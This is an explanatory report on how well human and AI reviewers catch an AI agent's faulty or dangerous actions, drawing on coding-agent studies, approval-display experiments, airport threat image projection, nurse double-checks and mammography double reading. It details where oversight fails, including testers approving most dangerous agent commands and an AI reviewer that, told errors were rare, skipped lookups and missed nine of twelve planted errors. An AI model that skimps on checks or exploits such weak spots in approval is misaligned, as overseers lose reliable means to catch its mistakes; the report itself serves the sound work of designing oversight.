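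*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, found a similar problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that people run generic checks when they need checks that could expose the specific fault.

Each participant completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

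Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). A validator only has to notice a fault and refuse, and by that standard they caught 32 (45%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person's checking got before the fault slipped through:

| What the participant did | Faults left in the code |
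|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the fault, but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Most participants who missed a fault had done some checking, but not a check that could have found it. In one task, for example, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

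The catch rate also depended heavily on the fault. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the billing task but only 8% in another task. A firm that planted only one kind of error could therefore get a high or low score depending on which kind it chose.

### Fatigue, poor displays or lack of knowledge?

A validator could approve a bad request because they are tired, cannot see the account number, or don't know what a suspicious invoice looks like. Fewer requests would address the first problem, a better screen the second, and training the third.

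*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of displays. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but a validator who sees only this final request cannot know that the file contains the raw invoice data.

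Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them bad. Twenty people used each of four displays:

| What the display showed | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
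| The same facts, organized around what the action would do | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

Adding the missing facts raised the catch rate by 22.5 percentage points. Organizing them better added another eight, but Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that this gain was due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved 24% of the bad requests. Poor displays are common in real products, where most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

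Missing facts are a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's result, because the dangerous command was on the screen. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of it either. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue accounts for at most the further 12-point drop in the share they caught. Many testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", or some may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls them both "professional testers" and "developers", and does not break down the results by skill.

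Skill did matter in the coding study. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A lack of knowledge also seems to explain the five cases in which participants produced output that revealed a fault but failed to recognize it, since they had the evidence in front of them.

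Knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the results, because they also varied with how the agent had done on the previous task. The twelve participants who met the hidden faults straight after the agent had visibly failed a task fixed 12 of 24. Six others, who had a successful task in between, fixed 1 of 11. The groups were small and may simply have differed in skill, but the gap fits the idea that a visible failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them.

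Participants' detection rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks uncovered the fault. This contrasts with the decline among Anthropic's testers, who faced far more prompts. The improvement suggests that feedback can outweigh fatigue, at least over six tasks.

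The causes can also reinforce each other. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, while 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. One prompt read "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

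The invoice firm could separate these causes for its own validators. When an employee approves a planted payment with a swapped account number, the firm could later show them the same request among a few acceptable ones, give them plenty of time and tell them to look for errors. An employee who now spots the swap had the knowledge and information to catch it the first time, so they probably missed it through inattention. If they spot it only after the firm puts the supplier's usual account number next to the new one, the approval screen needs changing. If they approve the payment even then, they need to learn why a changed account number is a warning sign.

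## What have airports learned from testing their own staff with planted threats?

Airports have planted test items in the work of their baggage screeners, the employees who inspect X-ray images of bags, for more than twenty years. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts images of fictional weapons and bombs into the X-ray images. Screeners log in individually and know the software is testing them, so they resemble employed validators more closely than anonymous crowdsourcing workers do.

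*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds a fictional threat to the images of between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. A screener who misses a fictional threat also gets a message. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

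The software has two versions. The version for cabin baggage projects a threat onto the image of a passenger's actual bag, much as a firm might change the account number on a real payment. The version for hold baggage, which screeners usually inspect in a separate room, can show a prerecorded image of an entire bag that isn't actually there. It also lets the airport plant images of harmless bags and count false alarms.

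### Reliability and validity

Before an airport retrains someone because of a low score, it should know whether the score is reliable and valid. **Score reliability** is the extent to which differences between people's scores reflect real differences between them and not chance. The usual model treats each person's score as a true score plus a random error, which gives:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

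A reliability of 0 means the differences between people's scores are all noise, and 1 means they are all real. Nobody can observe the true scores, so researchers estimate reliability by splitting each person's test items into two halves and correlating the scores on them. The correlation is high if the people who do well on one half also do well on the other.

**Validity** is how well a test score predicts performance on the real task, here finding real weapons. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, screeners who are good at spotting badly made fake images would score high month after month, even if they were no better than their colleagues at finding real weapons.

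Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, measured reliability in both kinds of screening. They followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months and compared each person's catch rates on even and odd days. The correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with all seven months. Comparing successive periods gave somewhat higher correlations, up to 0.58. They concluded that the scores were not reliable enough to judge individuals.

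The likely reason is that nearly everyone scored high. The screeners had practised on the same set of images for several weeks before the study, and there was little difference left between them to detect.

The results for hold baggage were much more reliable. Police experts picked 64 bombs, and the researchers combined each one with eight bags of varying difficulty. The 74 screeners found these images harder and differed more in how many bombs they caught. The correlation between their detection rates on even and odd days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen months.

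A screener's score can change over time despite that 0.94. Hofer and Schwaninger found a correlation of 0.75 between scores in the first eight months and the next eight, presumably because some people improved more than others or got worse. Validators' scores could change in the same way at a firm that spreads its planted payments over a year.

### How many planted items it takes to compare people

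Longer tests are more reliable because chance errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

The formula also corrects for splitting a test in half. Doubling the length (*k* = 2) raises Hofer and Schwaninger's 0.33 to about 0.50 and their best cabin-baggage figure, 0.58, to about 0.73. Their cabin scores were somewhat more reliable than the raw correlations suggest, but they were still weak grounds for singling anyone out.

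Buser and colleagues tested the formula on a far larger data set, 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 cabin-baggage screeners at one European airport over four years. The formula predicted the measured reliability well. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average catch rate was below 90%.

Textbooks on testing recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. For a test with a reliability of 0.7 at 100 items, the formula gives *k* = 1.71 to reach 0.8 and *k* = 3.86 to reach 0.9. The table compares these predictions with the airport's own figures and shows how long the invoice firm would need if it planted eight bad requests a month for each employee.

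| Reliability | Items needed, starting from 0.7 at 100 | Airport, first half-year | Airport, last half-year | Time at eight a month (second column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 93 | 189 | about a year |
| 0.8 | 171 | 159 | 324 | almost two years |
| 0.9 | 386 | 357 | 728 | about four years |

Scores from a single month of eight items would have a reliability of about 0.16, so 84% of the variance between the employees' scores would be due to chance. Even at the airport, where the average screener saw 345 planted threats every six months, many screeners saw too few for a reliability of 0.8. The share was a quarter in the first half-year and 82% in the last, partly because the number needed had doubled.

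It doubled because the screeners' catch rates rose over the four years. The random error in their scores shrank slightly, but the real differences between screeners shrank more. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. This makes sense if the airport wants to rank its staff. But low reliability is not necessarily bad, because it would also occur if all the screeners were excellent.

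How far these numbers apply to sign-off depends on how much validators' catch rates differ. If the average catch rate is 80%, a reliability of 0.7 after 100 items implies that people's true catch rates have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Validators may well vary more, since some might read every request while others approve requests without reading them. With a standard deviation of 20 points, eight items would be enough for a reliability of 0.73.

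### Do the scores predict who finds real weapons?

Airports also run covert tests, in which somebody tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues used these to check whether the scores were valid. For each covert test, they took the screener's average catch rate on planted threats in the six months before and after. They estimated how well this rate predicted the outcome, allowing for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

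Screeners who scored better on planted threats caught more real items in covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score went with 46% higher odds of passing a covert test (odds ratio 1.46, 95% interval about 1.25 to 1.72). Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests overall. If an average screener passes at that rate, one who scores a standard deviation above average would pass about 85%, and one who scores a standard deviation below would pass about 72%.

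These results come from 1,184 covert tests of 468 screeners. The published paper also mentions 1,194 tests and 474 screeners in places, and an odds ratio of 1.48. All three figures are probably left over from an earlier draft, because they match the one in Buser (2023), *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

Fairly good and fairly poor screeners differed by 13 points, but the difficulty of the test mattered much more. With the other factors at their baseline values, the model implies that an average screener passes about 82% of the easiest covert tests and 35% of the hardest. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation of 0.31 between planted-threat scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another. Planted items seem to be a valid way to compare screeners, but the evidence comes mostly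 from one airport.

The screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real ones. A screener who catches 90% of planted threats may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones, and a validator's score on planted payments could overstate accuracy in the same way.

A firm could run covert tests by having someone send a fraudulent invoice from outside, so that it passes through the mail system, the agent and the approval screen like any other invoice. It would need only a few tests per employee. The average screener in Buser and colleagues' analysis had 2.5 covert tests in four years, which is far too few to judge an individual screener, but the combined results showed whether the planted-threat scores were valid.

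Covert tests also cover what happens after an alarm. If screeners only see planted threats, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that their alarm was not a test. Validators could make the same mistake. An employee who refuses a payment and learns that it was not planted might decide that it must be fine, when it is more likely to be fraud.

### Fake threats that look fake

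Unrealistic images are probably one reason screeners catch more planted threats than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to float at an odd angle or pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

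The problem was mostly with trays of loose items. When the software projected a threat onto a tray holding a jacket or laptop, screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags. Crowded images were more convincing because they had more places where a weapon could plausibly be.

Unrealistic images inflate screeners' scores, just as recognizable planted payments would. Screeners may also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons, which would make the airport less safe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger suggest projecting more threats into bags, but still projecting some into trays so that screeners keep looking at the trays.

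Familiar images have a similar effect. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had about 1,000 threat images for each of its two types of machine and replaced at least 10% of them each year. The researchers could not tell whether catch rates rose because the screeners got better or because they remembered the images.

### Why people miss rare targets

Airports also plant threats because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In laboratory searches where 10% or fewer of the images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People searching for rare targets also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners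 Search for Threats*.

Researchers separate two possible explanations. People may become less able to tell targets from harmless objects (lower sensitivity), or they may demand stronger evidence before they report a target (a stricter criterion). With *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false refusal rate, the standard definitions are:

sensitivity = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

criterion = −½ [z(*c*) + z(*f*)]

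Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Suppose one validator catches 90% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, while a second catches 68% and wrongly refuses 2%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2.5, but the second has a stricter criterion for refusing requests.

In the invoice example, the second validator would make about nine mistakes a month and the first about 40, nearly all of them false refusals. But the second would miss three times as many bad payments. A validator who gets complaints about every good payment they hold up will naturally drift towards the second validator's stricter criterion for refusing payments.

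The prevalence effect seems to be almost entirely a change in people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they report a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity did not change detectably. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true figure may be lower. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and security officers, showed no detectable advantage over novices.

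Planted threats make targets less rare, but perhaps not by enough to make much difference. In the invoice example, eight planted and four real bad requests would raise prevalence from 1% to 3%, close to the 2.9% of bags that received a planted threat at Buser and colleagues' airport. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues collected compared targets at roughly that level with targets in half of the images, and still found a large effect. Across those experiments, each percentage point of prevalence changed the criterion by only about 0.05 standard deviations. If the same relationship holds for payments, adding two points should make little difference.

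Short bursts of frequent targets work better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained targets. Among these, the experimenters inserted ten blocks of 40 images, with targets in half the images, and gave feedback only during those blocks. The miss rate on the images where targets were rare fell to the level seen when targets were common, though false alarms rose. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so a firm that tried this would have to repeat the bursts often.

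The type of planted item matters too. Wolfe and colleagues found that people got better at spotting a rare tool when another tool appeared often, but a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, planting duplicate invoices may not help reviewers catch swapped account numbers.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets still work when people know about them. Their volunteers searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a real target. In one condition, the researchers added extra targets so that 44% of images had one, and told the volunteers why. These volunteers searched for longer before deciding that an image was clear (23 seconds instead of 14, in the first of two experiments). In the second experiment, which used shapes resembling tumours, volunteers in this condition caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability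 to tell targets from noise did not convincingly improve. The comparison condition had two people check each image, so the study does not isolate the effect of the extra targets. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment.

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger change of criterion in studies that gave people feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Threat image projection avoids this problem because it gives no feedback when a screener correctly clears an ordinary bag. A firm should likewise give feedback on planted payments, but not after every correct approval.

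The effect is less certain to carry over from looking at pictures to judging payments. When people classify things one at a time without feedback, making a category rare sometimes has the opposite result, and they include more borderline cases in it. Validators' work partly resembles those experiments because they seldom find out whether they were right. The low catch rates of Anthropic's testers suggest that people who approve an agent's actions lean towards saying yes, but those testers may have had other reasons for approving.

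### An AI reviewer that was told errors were rare

Firms also use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and they can change a model's expectations by rewriting its instructions. Lijo did this in an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026). One of Anthropic's Claude models reviewed 40 short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies. It could look up each figure in the companies' official filings, one at a time. Twelve of the briefs contained one wrong figure.

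When Lijo correctly told the reviewer that 30% of drafts had an error, it caught all 12 errors. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief and looked nothing up for 29 of the 40 briefs. It missed nine of the 12 errors. Warning the reviewer to treat the claimed error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

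The reviewer was mostly following its instructions. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, while skipping the check at an error rate of 3% would lose an expected 18 minutes (3% of 600). With the information it had, the reviewer's best choice was not to check, and the fault lay in the number it was given.

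People probably don't do this calculation before each approval, but judge how common errors are from what they have already found. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, point to strong evidence that what people have found in earlier searches shapes how they search next. A validator who has just approved 100 good payments may rely more on that experience than on an official error rate. Telling validators the true rate might therefore help them less than it helped Lijo's reviewer.

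The AI reviewer also corrected the wrong figure every time it looked it up, so it missed the error only when it didn't check. People can look at an error and still not recognize it, as some participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study. Lijo tested only one model on one kind of document, and notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

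## When does a second or third reviewer help?

Crowdsourcing clients often give the same question to several workers and take the majority answer. If three people answer a yes-or-no question, one of them can make a mistake without changing the result. Kashima and colleagues note that majority voting only works if workers are right reasonably often.

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) shows that as more workers answer each yes-or-no question, the majority's error rate falls towards zero if workers are right more than half the time on average. If they are right less than half the time, the error rate rises towards 100%. The proof assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that each worker is equally accurate on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no".

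Validators who approve almost everything are much more accurate on good requests than on bad ones. Li and Yu also prove a more general result that allows for this difference, and its guarantee depends on how accurate workers are on the kind of item they judge worse. So for a majority vote to catch more bad requests than one person would, reviewers must catch more than half of the bad requests on average, even if they are right about 99% of all requests.

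### Majority votes and single objections

Suppose three reviewers each have a catch rate of *c* and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them refuse a bad request is:

3*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³

The first term is the chance that exactly two refuse, and the second is the chance that all three do. If each reviewer has a catch rate of 60%, the majority catches 65%. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6% when a dangerous command appeared among their permission prompts. At that rate, a majority of three would catch only 5%, which is worse than one person alone, and a majority of five would catch 2%.

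The firm could instead block a request if anyone objects. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers refuses a bad request is:

1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

Three reviewers who each have a catch rate of 13.6% would together catch 36% under this rule. But the same formula applies to acceptable requests, with the false refusal rate in place of *c*. Two reviewers who each wrongly refuse 5% of acceptable requests will together refuse 9.75% of them.

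| Who decides | Catch rate if each catches 60% | Catch rate if each catches 13.6% | False refusal rate if each refuses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 13.6% | 5% |
| Two, either can block | 84% | 25% | 9.75% |
| Three, majority decides | 65% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Three, anyone can block | 94% | 36% | 14% |

A majority vote is good at preventing false refusals, so it suits a firm whose validators are careful but too suspicious. If validators approve too readily, the firm needs to let a single objection block the action.

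In the invoice example, the employees receive 1,980 acceptable requests and 20 bad ones a month. If each employee catches 60% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 5% of acceptable ones, one review per request stops 12 bad payments and holds up 99 good ones. A second reviewer who can also block payments would stop about five more bad payments and hold up 94 more good ones. If a review takes one minute and sorting out a false refusal takes ten, the second reviewer adds about 49 hours of work a month. The extra work could easily be worth it for large payments, but probably not for small ones.

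A common compromise is arbitration, in which a third person decides when the first two disagree. If the third person is no better than the others, arbitration gives the same result as a majority vote of three and fails in the same way when catch rates are low. It makes more sense if the third person is more experienced or has more time. The third person also knows that someone has objected, which an ordinary reviewer doesn't.

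Clients can also save money by adjusting the number of reviewers to the item. Kashima and colleagues describe methods that stop asking once the right answer is fairly clear and collect more answers while it is still uncertain. This is risky for sign-off because two people who approve a request without reading it will agree with each other, and these methods would then stop asking.

### Reviewers who miss the same requests

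All of these calculations assume that one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Suppose a quarter of bad payments have a swapped account number, and the approval screen doesn't show account numbers. Nobody can catch these, but each reviewer catches 80% of the other bad payments. One reviewer catches 60% of all bad payments, two catch 72%, and three catch 74%. No number of reviewers can catch more than 75%. If the firm knew only that each reviewer caught 60% and assumed independent errors, it would expect two reviewers to catch 84%.

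There is a general formula for two reviewers. If their average miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, then:

chance that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to miss the same requests. In this example, each reviewer misses 40%, so 16% would get past both if their misses were independent. The covariance adds 12 percentage points, so 28% get past both.

Covariance can also be negative. An employee who knows the suppliers well and a colleague who is good at spotting odd amounts might catch more between them than they would if their errors were independent. When choosing a second reviewer, the firm should therefore consider the kinds of errors each person misses as well as their overall catch rates.

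Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 AI advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. In the simulation, this happens on about one in 2,000 questions when the correlation is 0.2, and about one in 66 when it is 0.5. Someone who sees only the 14 identical answers can't tell whether they are all right or all wrong.

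### Adding a person to an automatic check

The Anthropic experiment can show how far a person's mistakes overlap with an AI classifier's. Anthropic reports how many commands each caught and how many only one of them caught, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
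| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands. The testers would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught six. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. The most likely explanation is that the commands the classifier missed also looked harmless to people.

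Adding the person therefore raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the person's errors had been independent of the classifier's, the total would have reached 90.5%, still a small gain, because the testers caught so little. A careful validator who caught 75% of what the classifier missed would have raised the total to 97%.

If a firm puts a validator behind a classifier, it should measure the validator's catch rate on the requests that the classifier lets through. A validator could score well on obvious planted items and add almost nothing, because the classifier would have blocked those items anyway. The firm should run its planted items through the classifier first and test the validator on the ones that get through.

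Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable if those people know the systems and pay more attention than the testers did, but the experiment gives no evidence that they would.

### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous. The evidence that this works is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of these three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and the third only measured how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

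Simulations with planted errors give clearer answers. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses detected more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

A larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, came out in March 2026. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. In one condition, one nurse checked the drugs alone, and in the other, both nurses separately checked details such as the drug and the dose. The researchers randomized the order of the conditions and planted 640 opportunities to catch an error.

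The table compares the trial's results with what two checkers would have caught if their errors had been independent.

| Nurses | One checker | Two checkers, if errors were independent | Two checkers, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

The second nurse helped, but only about half as much as expected if the two nurses' misses were independent. Nearly all of the benefit came from experienced nurses. Among less experienced nurses, two checkers caught no more errors than one did, and possibly fewer, though that difference could be due to chance. Separate checks by two nurses also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

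Oddly, the less experienced nurses did better alone than their senior colleagues did. The estimates for each group are uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and the exact figures may not hold up elsewhere. But the trial is the best available test of whether a second check by an employee catches planted errors, and its result for junior staff is discouraging.

### Radiologists who read the same X-rays

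Better evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where many European programmes have two specialists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands. Neither radiologist could see the other's opinion, and the programme recalled a woman for more tests if either was suspicious. This rule is the same as letting either validator block a payment.

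The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82. False alarms, meaning women recalled who turned out not to have cancer, rose from 2,312 to 2,842. Second reading therefore added about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers. Most of the extra cancers were small or at an early stage, and some might never have harmed the patient.

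Coolen and colleagues' figures also give a rough idea of how much the readers' mistakes overlapped. There were 866 cancers, including those that came to light before the next screening. The first readers found 71% and missed 250. If the second readers had been equally good and their errors independent, they would have found about 178 of those 250, but they found 82. Some of the rest were probably invisible on the X-ray, just as a reviewer can't see a swapped account number on a screen that doesn't show account numbers.

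The benefit was less certain in a smaller study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, where double reading found 148 cancers among 28,636 women and single reading found 137. This 8% increase is not far below the 13% in the Dutch study, but with so few cancers it could be due to chance. Coolen and colleagues point out that this programme settled disagreements by consensus and arbitration, whereas theirs recalled a woman whenever either reader was suspicious.

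### Less effort when someone else will check

Errors can also become correlated because people try less hard when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. The 2026 nursing trial measured this by comparing nurses' performance when they checked alone and when they were the first of two checkers. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone.

Two reviewers can do worse than one if knowing about each other lowers their individual catch rates enough. Suppose a validator working alone catches 60% of bad payments. If two validators make independent errors and each catches less than 37%, together they will catch less than 60%. For a validator who catches 80% alone, the threshold is 55%.

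Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without the "safety net" of a second reader, and mammography studies can't easily rule this out. If radiologists would be more careful alone, the figure of 82 extra cancers overstates what a second reader adds.

A firm could limit this loss of effort by having a second person review a random sample of requests, without telling the first reviewer which ones. The first reviewer could then never rely on a colleague to catch a particular mistake. This would also save time, but the second reviewer would miss any mistakes outside the sample. If the firm wants two reviews of every very large payment, it would have to accept some loss of effort on those payments or measure it with planted items.

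### Separate reviews and countersignatures

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for some biometric identifications. Many approval systems also ask a second person to countersign after seeing the request and the first person's approval. A countersignature may show that two people agreed to take responsibility, but it is weaker evidence that both checked.

The same ambiguity exists in hospitals. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that double-checks range from independent verification to confirming what a colleague has just said. The record shows a completed check in both cases. The reasons the review gives for nurses not following the procedure include interruptions, high workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Most of these would also apply to people who approve payments.

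Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied what happens when second readers can see the first reader's decision. They used records of 1.1 million women from 43 English screening centres, only some of which hid the first decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. Seeing a decision not to recall made no detectable difference.

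The second finding is more relevant to sign-off because a countersigner usually sees an approval. It suggests that seeing the approval may do little harm when almost everything is approved. But an earlier Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger effect. Programmes detected 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first decision, compared with 76% when they could. In that study, women were recalled whenever the readers disagreed, while the English centres used arbitration.

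Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected after arbitration. Their comparison was not randomized either, and even the first readers behaved somewhat differently at the centres that hid decisions. The evidence for separate reviews is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

Separate review is easy to arrange in software, however. The approval system can hide the first decision until the second reviewer has answered, and show each person the original order and invoice instead of a colleague's summary. Unlike two nurses on a busy ward, two employees approving payments don't need to stand next to each other or talk.

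### Reviewers who ask the same AI tool

Two reviewers who cannot see each other's decisions are still not independent if both ask the same AI assistant whether a payment looks right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI as a single authoritative source that many individuals consult privately. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that peer reviewers who receive AI suggestions may converge on the same opinions, even though a person still writes each review.

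People adopt some of an assistant's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. With an AI assistant, reviewers caught most of its mistakes but followed some incorrect recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right.

Sharing a tool does not always make people's errors more alike, though. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught four groups of 84 medical trainees to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Each trainee judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers then calculated the accuracy of a majority vote of three people from the same group, and what it would have been if their errors had been independent.

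| When trainees had AI help | One person | Majority of three | Majority of three, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Shared help from the AI during the task made the votes more independent. The AI was right about 25 of the 30 scans, so it probably corrected mistakes that many trainees would otherwise have shared. When the AI was wrong, trainees who had help only during the task also disagreed with it two-thirds of the time. They could see the whole scan for themselves, and they had a reason to question the AI because the best performers won a prize.

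However, these figures are for accuracy, and one group was more accurate but caught fewer cancers. Trainees who had AI help only during the task caught 70.6% of cancers, about eight percentage points fewer than those who never had help. They were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms. The same could happen at a firm that gives its validators an AI assistant, and the firm would miss it if it measured only the share of right answers.

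Hiding the AI's answer from people doesn't guarantee that they judge independently, but it can still be part of a more accurate process. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI, using more than 41,000 human judgements in areas such as skin cancer diagnosis and detecting fake videos. In the first, people saw the AI's advice before making a final decision. In the second, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, another person who hadn't seen the AI's answer decided. The second method was more accurate overall, by about 4.5 percentage points.

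But when the AI was wrong, separate judgements did about 12 points worse than people who had seen its advice and 17 points worse than people working alone. When the first person correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time. The two people had no contact with the AI or each other, so they probably agreed this rarely because the same cases were hard for everyone.

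Sign-off matters most when the AI is wrong. If the firm had an AI reviewer and one employee review each payment, with a second employee to break ties, a bad payment that the AI cleared would be stopped only if both employees refused it. Berger and colleagues' rule improves accuracy because the AI in their data was right 77% of the time, but that doesn't make the rule a good way to catch the AI's mistakes. A firm that uses an AI reviewer should let either the AI or a person block a payment.

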